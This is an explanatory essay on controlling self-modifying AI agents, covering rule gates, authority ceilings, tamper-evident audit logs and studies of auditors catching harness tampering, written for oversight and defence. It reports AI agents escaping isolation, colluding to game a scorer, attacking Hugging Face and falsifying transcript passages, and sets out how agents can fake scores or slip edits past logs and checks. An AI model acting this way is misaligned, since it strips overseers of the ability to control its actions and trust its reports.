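After each turn, an evaluator scores the agent's progress. If the score stalls or drops sharply and a more detailed check also finds a failure, the agent receives a notice and may write a rule to prevent a repeat. The rule takes effect provisionally. Where possible, the gate then replays up to three past sessions that failed in a similar way and up to two "protected" sessions that scored well on some measure. The rule becomes permanent only if it raises the target score by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in one of the failed sessions and no score in any replayed session falls by 0.05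 or more.

Across 16 runs with four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate kept 1,244. Of the 383 it rejected after a replay, 211 had helped with the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. A gate that checked only whether a rule fixed its problem would have accepted all 211. The coding agent's company should expect the same pattern, since an instruction to skip slow tests could well fix a missed deadline but let new bugs through.

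The gate probably missed many other harmful rules. If a rule damages one in ten of the cases that used to work, two cases chosen at random will reveal the damage only 19% of the time. When replay wasn't possible, the gate used the next three sessions instead and had no protected cases. This happened throughout the four runs on Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks, and the gate rejected nothing in those runs.

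Agents with the harness had higher average task completion than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. The study did not include an agent that kept every rule it wrote, so the results can't separate the benefit of the gate from the benefit of having rules. Agents with the harness cost 1.72 times as much to run overall and took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

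One run got worse although every permanent rule had passed the gate. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, one OpenAI model began 0.017 ahead of the version without the harness and ended 0.016 behind it, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have conflicted, or there may have been too many for the model to use well. A second check, which retested the whole set of rules on stored cases, missed the decline because it tested for large drops in single cases, and the loss was small and spread across many tasks. Clause 4 addresses this drift problem by comparing each version with the approved one.

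Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent isn't trying to defeat the gate. Without that assumption, their provisional rules would be risky, since a bad rule can take effect before the gate rejects it. The coding agent's gate can avoid this risk by testing each proposal in a sandbox with no access to real customers or systems. This is harder for an agent that learns in the middle of a conversation.

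### A ceiling that good results can't raise

After a month of clean changes, the company may want to give the coding agent more authority, such as letting it merge its own bug fixes, which until then needed a person's approval. But the agent that produced the good record is also the one that would gain the authority, so the company has to decide how much new authority that record can justify.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose fixing a ceiling on the agent's authority when the user grants it. Below the ceiling, authority can shrink at any time and grow if the agent meets stated conditions. Nothing the agent does can raise the ceiling, which only a new grant from the user can replace. The rule is

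P = P′ ∩ B

where P′ is the set of effects that someone proposes to allow, B is the ceiling, and P is the set that the monitor allows. Suppose B covers editing code, running tests and merging fixes. The agent starts with the first two and earns the third after 20 clean nights. If it then proposes to add access to the payroll database, the monitor drops that from the set, even after a thousand clean nights.

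A second limit, the "transition envelope", lists the kinds of change to the agent that leave the grant in force. The company might include prompt edits but not a switch to another model. The monitor would then suspend the grant if the model changed, even if the agent requested no new permissions. This applies the earlier rule that a major change from outside should suspend the agent's permission to modify itself. The envelope can also cover changes in the task, because an agent that moves from testing code to deploying it needs more authority even though none of its own parts have changed.

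Zhang and Zhang prove that no self-modification can carry the agent's effects past the ceiling, B. The monitor admits an action only if its requested effects are inside P, and P is inside B. The proof then assumes that an action's actual effects never exceed the requested ones. It also assumes that every protected effect goes through the monitor, that an agent passes on no more authority than it has, and that the agent can't alter the monitor. A changed tool may do more than its name and arguments suggest, so the monitor has to check what the tool actually does.

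The theorem covers only the ceiling, so it doesn't protect against harm below it. A ceiling that lets the agent merge fixes also lets it merge bad changes. Zhang and Zhang add that evidence the agent can produce itself may improve reliability but shouldn't count towards a security guarantee. To guard against an agent that fakes its results, the company has to assume the agent is already using all of B. A tighter guarantee needs something the agent can't supply, such as an independent evaluator or a person's signature.

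*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to software that trades on a person's behalf. Choosing the ceiling is hard because one high enough for everything the agent might need next year will allow a lot of damage this year, while with a low one the agent will again have to ask for approval often.

### Authority across forks and rollbacks

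A ceiling on each version doesn't limit what several versions can do together, as when two successors each inherit the full budget. The ledger that Zhu and Wang propose prevents this by enforcing

spending by all versions so far + budgets of all active versions ≤ original grant

Suppose the first version spends 30 of its 100 units and then splits. Its two successors get 45 and 25 of the remaining 70. The first successor spends 15, and the operators roll it back to older code. The restored version can have at most 30 units, because 45 of the original 100 have been spent and the other successor holds 25.

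Permissions can also combine in ways that budgets can't show. One successor might keep the right to read payroll records, while the other keeps the right to email people outside the company. Neither could leak the records alone, but if the first gives the second a file, they can do so together without anyone having authorised it. Zhu and Wang therefore require one agent to hold permission for the whole action, including the data's source and destination. This works only if the checkpoint can trace the text in the email to payroll, which it may not be able to do if the successors exchanged the text through a channel that the ledger doesn't cover.

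A self-modifying agent could also supply its own reviewers, for example by submitting a change with three approvals under different names, all from copies it controls. The ledger keeps a fixed record of who controls each reviewer and rejects an approval if the same party controls the reviewer and the proposing agent. For the coding agent, this means the reviewers' prompts belong in the protected core, because the reviewers' approval adds no assurance if the agent can edit their instructions.

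The operators can issue a new grant only after every version under the old one has stopped. This prevents old and new permissions from overlapping, but it is inconvenient for a company that wants to add to a busy agent's budget. In further tests, a separate checker caught all 28 records that the researchers had falsified, and the ledger stayed consistent through 16 simulated crashes.

### The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

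The theorems of Zhang and Zhang and of Zhu and Wang assume that every important action passes through a checkpoint. In July 2026, that assumption failed for a large group of OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running under reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

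The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

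On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which the task is to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared an internal service that was not designed to separate its users, and about 1,200 found a way to communicate through it. Most of those that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They formed large joint projects to trick the automated scorer, and on 11 July one of these grew into an attack on Hugging Face involving about 700 agents.

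The agents' motive is relevant to clause 2. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that they had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, but they already had a way to produce the answers and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had set up no such check. Some of the agents took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task.

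OpenAI detected and investigated unexpected behaviour, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, but did not at first connect that behaviour with the attack on Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk by OpenAI to reconstruct the discovery. After its internal investigation, OpenAI asked for its credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. It found out only then that its own agents were responsible for the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July, ten days after the attack began.

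The attack had wound down long before then, on 12 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs ended at the same time, so their account is not evidence that the attack was stopped deliberately.

Outside investigators have examined only part of what happened. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period started on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later. The investigators' remit excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's response. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents had falsified, which is a problem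 for anyone who relies on a log that the agent can alter.

### Whether containment failed or only its execution

The obvious defence of containment is that OpenAI's arrangement did not meet Anderson's requirements. The shared service let the agents reach one another by a route that no checkpoint controlled, and the models exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure that was evidently too complicated for anyone to check fully. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises missed warning signs and gaps in monitoring and governance. On this view, the lesson is to build the boundary properly and monitor it. OpenAI similarly concludes that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be robust and independent of one another.

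A second barrier adds far more protection when it fails independently of the first. If each barrier fails 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail once in 10,000 times. The second barrier adds almost nothing if one flaw in a shared service can disable both.

A sceptic can reply that failures always come from execution. Anderson noted in 1972 that every known team of testers had broken into its target, and OpenAI has far more money and security staff than most companies that will run self-modifying agents. A useful agent also needs some connection to the outside world, if only to install packages, and each connection is a possible way out.

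Having more agents also makes it more likely that one of them will find a gap. If 10,000 agents search independently and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing a gap, the chance that at least one notices it is above 99.99%. If the agents can communicate, that one can tell the others. A company that tests its containment with a single agent would badly underestimate this risk.

The sceptic is right about large, shared systems that run many capable agents at once. I. J. Good's condition that the machine be docile looks hard to do without there, because nobody has shown that the boundary around such a system can be made small enough to check. The incident shows that a company can believe it has isolated its agents when it has not. It doesn't refute the reference monitor, though, because the agents did not defeat one.

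The coding agent is an easier case. The company can run it on one machine, with a read-only copy of the approved packages and no services shared with other agents. The installer can be short, and the agent doesn't need the internet to fix bugs in one codebase. These restrictions are somewhat inconvenient, and they would be much harder to accept for a laboratory whose agents need to install new software and run experiments across thousands of machines.

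Even so, the agent will sometimes face the pressure that started the trouble at OpenAI. Some bugs can't be fixed as the ticket specifies, and some of the evaluator's tasks will be faulty. If the agent can score only by passing, it has a reason to study the evaluator, and keeping the tests secret may make it more likely to look for them. The company can reduce that pressure by accepting "this task is impossible" as a valid answer and having a person check it. It should also plant a few tasks it knows are impossible, and stop the agent if it tries to reach the evaluator during them.

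## What an audit log can and cannot show

Suppose the operators notice in October that the coding agent has begun to disable slow tests. They want to know which of its changes caused this and whether the gate should have refused that change. By then the installer has replaced the harness dozens of times, so they have to rely on the log rather than the running version.

### What each entry must hold

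An auditor can check an old change properly only if its entry holds:

- the version that was running before the change;
- the exact difference between that version and the proposed one;
- who or what proposed the change, including the model and prompts it used;
- the evidence the gate had, such as test results and reviews;
- the decision, and who made it;
- the version of the charter in force.

The last item is easy to forget, but it matters because the revised clause 4 limits the total change from the approved version. If the agent had already moved 1.5 points from that version, a further change of 1 point would breach the revised clause, although it complied with the original. Refused changes need entries too, because clause 5 counts failed drift tests.

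Even a complete audit log can prove something only once someone has stated the claim to be proved. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to check it and who writes them, and a rule for deciding whether it holds. "Every change passed the gate" is not specific enough. A better claim would be that every change in October had a passing result for the identical files, under version 3 of the charter, before the installer copied them. The evaluator and the installer would each write their own record.

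One authentic counterexample contradicts this claim. To support it, an auditor needs evidence for every October change and evidence that no change is missing. If the evidence supports the claim for 30 changes but the record of one more has disappeared, the claim is undecidable under Zhao's rule. That seems right, because the missing record may describe a counterexample.

Zhao uses an invented firm to show why it matters who writes a record. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment. The agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation of one such email, but the server that issues permissions had no approval for it. If the server's record was complete, the email broke the policy, whatever the agent's own log contained. Similarly, the words "operator approved" in the coding agent's log are weak evidence if the agent wrote them. The operator should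 sign a fingerprint of the exact change, though a signature doesn't show that the operator understood the change.

### A chain of five entries

The entries also have to stay as they were. A hash function computes such a fingerprint, a short value of fixed length, and with a good one nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same value. In a hash chain, the value stored with each entry also depends on the value before it:

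h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the value stored with entry i. In a toy example, H multiplies the previous value by 31, adds the new entry, and keeps the remainder after division by 997. The chain starts from 1, and its entries are the dollar costs of five changes. Someone later alters the third cost from 950 to 95.

| Entry | Original cost | Original value | Altered cost | Recalculated value |
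|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 151 | 120 | 151 |
| 2 | 80 | 773 | 80 | 773 |
| 3 | 950 | 985 | 95 | 130 |
| 4 | 60 | 685 | 60 | 102 |
| 5 | 200 | 498 | 200 | 371 |

The third value changes, and so does every value after it. If the culprit leaves the old values in place, anyone who recalculates the chain will find a mismatch at entry 3. The toy function is useless for security because a cost of 1,947 gives the same third value as 950. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256-bit values, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry that gives the same value.

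In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) proposed linking records in this way to prove when a document existed. They compared the method to a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make tampering hard to hide, but they recognized that a forger could prepare an entire fake chain. Someone with full control of the coding agent's log could enter 95, recalculate the last three values, and give the auditor a chain with no mismatches.

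The defence is to store a value with an outsider. An auditor who received 498 on the night of the fifth change will see that the chain now ends in 371. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and its current hash has appeared in the *New York Times*. The coding agent's company could send the latest value to its auditor every night. The value doesn't disclose the entries, but an outsider could use it to test guesses about a short, predictable entry, so each entry should include a random number.

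The recipient must be independent of anyone who might rewrite the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that an append-only log inside the operator's own trust domain still requires outsiders to trust the operator. The defence also protects only entries made before the last value was sent. If the company sends one each midnight, an intruder at noon can still rewrite that morning's entries. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey devised a partial remedy that prevents an intruder from secretly altering entries made before the break-in, even on a machine that is no longer trusted. *NovaFabric*, a 2026 design for recording agents' runs, builds on a tradition that includes their method.

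### One entry among a million

To check an early entry against the latest value of a hash chain, an auditor has to process every entry in between. This is quick for 50 changes but slow for a log of every action that thousands of agents take.

A Merkle tree shortens the check by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. With eight entries, the company can prove that entry 3 is in the log by supplying the entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines these in order and compares the result with the root the company sent out earlier.

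*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) showed that proving an entry is in a log of N entries takes about log₂ N hashes, so each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, and a log of the billion decisions that Anthropic's monitor makes in a month would need about 30.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach built a log of 80 million events in which 3 kilobytes of data were enough to prove that any one event was present. A plain hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. Their design also makes it possible to prove that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. Without that proof, a company could show one history to its auditor and another to a regulator, each internally consistent. The auditor and regulator can detect this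 by comparing the root hashes they received, or the company can publish one root hash for everybody.

Merkle trees are a mature technology. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses them to protect billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026).

### Changes that never reached the log

A hash can't reveal that an event was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The log protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event does. This gap is especially serious for a self-modifying agent, because the harness it edits may also write the log.

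*Hearsay* (2026) proposes checking a harness's record against a ledger of every request to the model and every reply, kept by a separate process outside the harness's control. Material that appears only in the ledger suggests an omission from the harness's record, and material that appears only in the harness's record suggests an invention or a rewrite. Giving examiners the ledger to read did not improve their answers, so the comparison has to be mechanical. Each record format requires a rule of 15 to 26 lines and a short list of exceptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

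This would catch a model call that the coding agent's harness left out of the log. It would miss a script that the agent wrote in the afternoon to edit a tool at midnight without calling the model. But a change to a harness, unlike an email, can be checked afterward in the files. Every morning, an outside program can compare the running files with the last version in the log, and any difference reveals an unrecorded change.

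The agent could still make a change after one check and undo it before the next. More frequent checks shorten that interval, but the installer required by clause 3 is the better protection. Zhao points out that no set of records can rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path. An argument that the log is complete therefore depends on containment.

### False entries and unreadable changes

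A faithful log preserves false statements too. Crosby and Wallach's design guarantees that nobody can secretly remove or alter an entry, but they accept that a malicious user of the log could insert garbage. In *Hearsay*, most of what the examiners cited from the ledger was the agent's own words, and the ledger proves only that the agent produced them. If the coding agent describes a change as "faster tests" when the change skips tests, a perfect hash chain will preserve that description. It would also have preserved the passages that agents falsified in the Hugging Face transcripts.

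The auditor should therefore rerun the tests on the old and new versions where possible, instead of relying on the agent's account of the results. To allow this, the log entry has to identify the test data, the package versions and the number of attempts as well as the score.

Weight changes are harder to audit. Changing the last digit of one weight among 100 billion changes the model's hash as completely as replacing the whole model would. A changed hash proves that the files differ but does not show how the model's behaviour differs. A laboratory could also store the exact difference, but at two bytes per weight, that would be about 200 gigabytes of numbers that nobody could interpret.

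A useful log entry for a weight change records how the laboratory produced the new weights, including the data, code and settings, and test results from before and after the change. An auditor can read the code and search the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that trusted chips could also rerun part of a declared job to check the declaration. A matching result would be good evidence that the recorded training took place, but it would not show what the model learned from it.

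The coding agent's weights are frozen, so a matching hash would be enough if the company ran the model itself. If it rents the model from a provider, it has no weights to hash.

### Agents that run from their log

Most agents write their log alongside their work, so the two can differ. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that removes this separation by calculating the agent's current state from a log of events, a design called event sourcing. Each event has an identifier, a type, its content, the person or component responsible, a time, and often a pointer to the event that caused it. A new rule or prompt is also an event, so it can't become part of the agent's state without being in the log.

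ActiveGraph can rebuild any earlier state by replaying the log. A language model may answer the same request differently the second time, so ActiveGraph stores each reply under a hash of the request and reuses it. In strict mode, the software runs the agent's components again and stops at the first event that differs from the record.

ActiveGraph can also fork a run by copying its events up to some point and continuing with one thing changed. If an operator changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, only the steps from 150 onward need new model calls. The coding agent's gate could fork last week's work at the point where the agent proposed a new prompt and check which bug fixes came out differently. The gate would need several forks with the new prompt and several with the old one, because the model calls after the fork are live and their results may differ by chance.

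Nakajima demonstrated the system by having it research three companies for an investor. The run produced 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and a second run gave an identical log. All the replies came from recordings, so the match shows that replay works under ideal conditions. Nakajima did not build or test a self-improving agent, and presents the benefits for self-modification as possibilities the design opens up.

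The components are not allowed to read the clock or outside files directly, because replay would then give different results. The software detects violations only afterwards, and an agent that writes its own components could easily break this rule by accident. Replay can restore the agent's earlier rules, but it can't undo what the agent did to a customer's database. The program that calculates the agent's state also belongs in the protected core, because an agent able to edit it could change what every event in the log means.

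### Evidence from the hardware

Outsiders who doubt that a log is complete can look for evidence in the hardware. In hardware attestation, a protected component of a computer hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the owner can't easily extract. An auditor can then confirm that the machine started with the approved installer. Attestation doesn't show whether the installer later accepted a bad change, or whether the company ran another copy on a different machine. Such schemes also depend on protecting the hardware from an attacker with complete physical access to it, as Crosby and Wallach observe, and a company under suspicion has that access to its own machines.

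Measuring computing use could reveal undeclared training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips do, lets outsiders verify the record, and shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose a centre's 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and outsiders can verify 700,000 of them. The remaining 20,000 are too few for a secret training run that needs 100,000 but more than enough for one that needs 500, and rewriting a prompt needs almost none. Compute accounting is therefore a reasonable check on the training of large successors but has no value for checking the coding agent's nightly edits.

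A laboratory could also train the successor in a secret data centre. To make this harder, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests tracing random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. It also describes network taps, which record a random sample of the data passing between parts of a computing cluster so that inspectors can compare it with what the declared work should produce. If a tap recorded 1% of messages at random, it would miss an undeclared job that sent 500 messages about 0.7% of the time, and one that sent a single message 99% of the time.

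*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic for later verification. It leaves open which workloads should be allowed and whether declared workloads comply. An auditor could use such a gateway to look for undeclared training, but would still need the charter and the change log to judge the declared training.

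### Scattered records and monitoring costs

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes what practitioners find difficult about monitoring. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. It lists fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier, because records from separate components are hard to collect and combine. With many agents, communication delays also make it impossible to record all their states at the same instant.

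The coding agent's evaluator, installer and build server may each keep a log on a different machine. If their clocks differ by two minutes, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a test result came before or after the installation. Hashes can show the order without accurate clocks. If the installer's entry includes the hash of the evaluator's result, the result must have existed before the entry was written.

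Several participants in Rao and colleagues' workshop said that comprehensive monitoring is expensive, and some said that organisations may avoid it for that reason. Long agent tasks are especially expensive to monitor, and qualified staff are hard to find. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how much monitoring costs or how often companies skip it. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that a company that gives up monitoring to save money has made a deliberate choice. It lists disabling permanent logs for speed among the design decisions that make a system ungovernable.

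The storage and work required are a weak excuse for not logging changes, at least for a system like the coding agent. Fifty entries with their test results take little storage, and the gate has to produce the results anyway. Recording and reviewing everything the agent does by day takes much more of both.

### The European logging duty

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Each system must be able to record events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and monitor its operation. The rule applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

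Article 12 links logging to substantial modifications, which gives providers a good reason to log every self-modification. Whether a change counts as substantial depends on whether the provider planned it, and nobody can tell that without a record of what changed. The article doesn't list what a log entry should contain, except for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

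Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, outside copies or any test of completeness. A provider could apparently meet its wording with a log that only the provider controls. Zhao adds that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about a system.

### Why logs go unread

Crosby and Wallach note that tampering with a log can't be detected if nobody examines the log. The most obvious reason for not reading one is its length. At ten seconds each, a person would need more than 300 years without sleep to read a billion of a monitor's decisions. Crosby and Wallach's log can attach labels to entries, return all those with a given label, and prove that it left none out. An auditor could therefore ask for every change labeled as touching the evaluator, but the search would miss the edit to a shared helper function if that edit were labeled only "tool".

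Privacy can also limit what an auditor sees, because the coding agent's log may contain customers' names from bug reports. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that companies can't legally share personal data in activity logs without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, hashes a digest of each entry's content instead of the encrypted content itself, so operators can erase old personal data without breaking the chain. An auditor can then confirm that a decision took place and what it was, but can't examine the erased details to judge whether it was right.

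Companies also keep logs secret for commercial reasons. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that some organisations benefit from hiding it. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report are an example. With a Merkle tree, a company can disclose one entry and prove it is genuine without revealing the others. The auditor should choose the entry after the company has sent out the tree's root. Otherwise, the company can prepare a few good entries to show.

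A person can read a log of the coding agent's changes more easily than a log of everything it does. The charter could require this with a sixth clause:

6. The installer records every proposed change, including those that the gate refuses, with the earlier version, the exact difference, the proposer, the evidence, the decision and the charter version. Every night it sends the latest hash to an outside auditor. Self-modification stops if the running agent differs from the last version in the log. Before renewing permission under clause 5, an operator reads every entry since the last renewal.

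A system that makes one change a night adds about seven entries a week to its audit log, few enough for the operator to repeat the tests behind any that look odd.

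## How well auditors find forbidden changes

An operator who reads every log entry can still miss a forbidden change. For example, the coding agent might rewrite its reporting tool in 200 lines, of which 198 are sensible and two replace the measured score with a perfect one. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) tested how often language models catch such edits. They use "harness tampering" to mean changes that make an agent look better without improving it, or that break rules such as those on access and record-keeping.

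### Where an edit acts and what it breaks

Wang and colleagues label each case on two axes, one of which is the role of the code where the failure occurs. Execution code runs a version of the agent, evaluation code scores it, and selection code keeps or discards it. Recording code stores versions, results and decisions, and propagation code passes them on to later rounds.

The other axis is the obligation that the edit breaks. The table lists the seven obligations, with examples for the coding agent.

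| Obligation | What must hold | How the coding agent could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A score supports the conclusion people draw from it | It counts closed tickets as fixed bugs |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | It logs a failed test as passed |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows its set procedure | It rounds scores up before the gate compares them |
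| Access boundaries | Actions stay within what the agent may reach | Its new tool reads the hidden answers |
| Protected artifacts | A protected object keeps its contents | It edits the evaluator |
| Provenance | Each item carries its true source and version | It files an old version's score under the new version |
| Completeness | Nothing required is missing | It leaves failed runs out of the log |

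The labels depend only on what the code did before and after the change, not on the agent's intent or whether the change helped it. An agent that drops failed runs from its log by mistake is therefore labelled as tampering with its harness. This suits a charter, since the log is incomplete either way, but it means the tampering count can include accidents as well as attempts to cheat.

### Planted edits in real changes

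Nobody has reliable labels for which edits in real runs break an obligation, so Wang and colleagues planted edits with known labels. They took recorded changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one to five pairs of edits into each change. Both edits in a pair go in the same place and appear to do the same job, but only one breaks an obligation. Because Sol wrote both, an auditor can't succeed just by recognising its style.

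Auditors had two tasks, each with about 1,800 samples. For classification, they received the whole change, the original files and the lines to judge. For localization, which is closer to a real audit, they had to find the forbidden lines themselves.

| Auditor | Classified correctly | Forbidden edits located | Harmless edits flagged | Cost of localization test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
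| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | $4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

The share of forbidden edits an auditor finds means little by itself. The trained Qwen model located 83.4% of them, nearly as many as Opus 5, because it flagged almost everything.

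Sol audited edits it had written, which could have given it an advantage. But Opus 5, from another company, did better at classification, so any advantage was probably small.

Auditors found it harder to explain what was wrong. In the test where they had to find the edits themselves, Sol did best, naming the right obligation for 61.3% of the forbidden edits. Missed edits counted as wrong. An operator who receives an alarm may therefore still have to work out which clause the agent broke.

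### How many alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 edits, of which 1% are forbidden. At the rates in the table, Luna would find about 75 of the 100 forbidden edits. It would also wrongly flag 6.3% of the other 9,900, or about 624 edits, so only about one in nine flagged edits would be forbidden.

Sol would find 12 more forbidden edits but would also raise about 300 more false alarms. Gemini 3.7 Flash would find only 25 forbidden edits, but it would raise only about 20 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms would be real. If a person needs ten minutes to check an alarm, checking all of Luna's would take about 117 hours, and checking all of Gemini's would take less than eight. A company with many agents and few reviewers might reasonably start with Gemini, even though it misses most of the forbidden edits.

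The coding agent's company has an easier choice. If the agent makes ten harmless edits a night, Luna would raise four or five false alarms a week and Sol six or seven. An operator can check that many alarms from either auditor, so the company should use the one that finds more forbidden changes.

### What Luna found in real runs

Wang and colleagues then had Luna audit published records from five systems. The harness changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents, AFlow and ADAS, which writes new agents in code. ScientistOne, an automated research system, changes its workspace instead.

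These rates include false alarms. If an iteration contains ten harmless edits and Luna's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.063)^10 ≈ 0.48

The last column of the table extends this calculation by giving the number of harmless edits per iteration that would produce the observed rate without tampering.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Harmless edits that would give this rate |
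|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 29 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 20 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 15 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 3 |

AFlow's rate could easily be mostly noise. The ADAS findings look less like chance. Independent false alarms frequent enough to affect 84.6% of iterations would produce about 1.8 findings per iteration, but ADAS averaged 1.12. Most iterations have one finding and few have several, which suggests a common cause. The cause could be a breach that ADAS repeats or a harmless behavior that Luna repeatedly flags by mistake.

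The 6.3% false-alarm rate may be wrong for ordinary edits. Each planted harmless edit sits where a forbidden one would also make sense, often in code that scores or records results, so it looks more suspicious than a change to a file viewer. That could make the rate too high. But Sol wrote these edits to comply, while real edits can be half-finished or ambiguous, so the rate could also be too low. The rate counts only alarms on the planted edits, not on the rest of the change. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's predictions by hand, but the rates for real runs count everything that Luna flagged.

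A company can measure how often its auditor catches forbidden edits by planting some in copies of its agent's past changes. It needs to plant a fair number, because if the auditor finds 15 out of 20, the true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

The final best agents still carried an average of 5.2 findings in Hyperagents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and some of these dated from the first ten of 80 or more iterations. Their survival doesn't confirm that the findings are real, since later versions inherit harmless edits as readily as harmful ones. But if they are real, a mistake by the gate at change 5 does far more harm than one at change 45.

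The kinds of finding also differed. In Hyperagents, which lets the agent edit the modification procedure itself, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% of the findings concerned recording, and an auditor who looked only at the evaluator would have missed all of them.

### Breaches that no single edit shows

Luna examined one iteration at a time, so its results don't cover breaches spread over several. Suppose the coding agent changes a tool so that it saves test results for reuse. A week later the agent lengthens the time before saved results expire, and two weeks after that it lets saved results count towards the score. Each edit is defensible, but together they let a new version inherit an old version's score. An auditor has a better chance of seeing this in the total difference between the approved version and the current one, so the company should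 have it examine that difference as well as each iteration.

Auditors can share blind spots, just as the models that review Ouroboros's edits can. Luna missed 25.1% of the planted edits and Sol missed 13.3%. Together they would miss about 3.3% if their errors were independent, and as much as 13.3% if Luna also missed every edit that Sol missed. The true figure may be closer to 13.3% because the two models come from the same family. The same problem arises when the auditor and the agent run on the same model, because the auditor may find the agent's mistakes as reasonable as the agent did.

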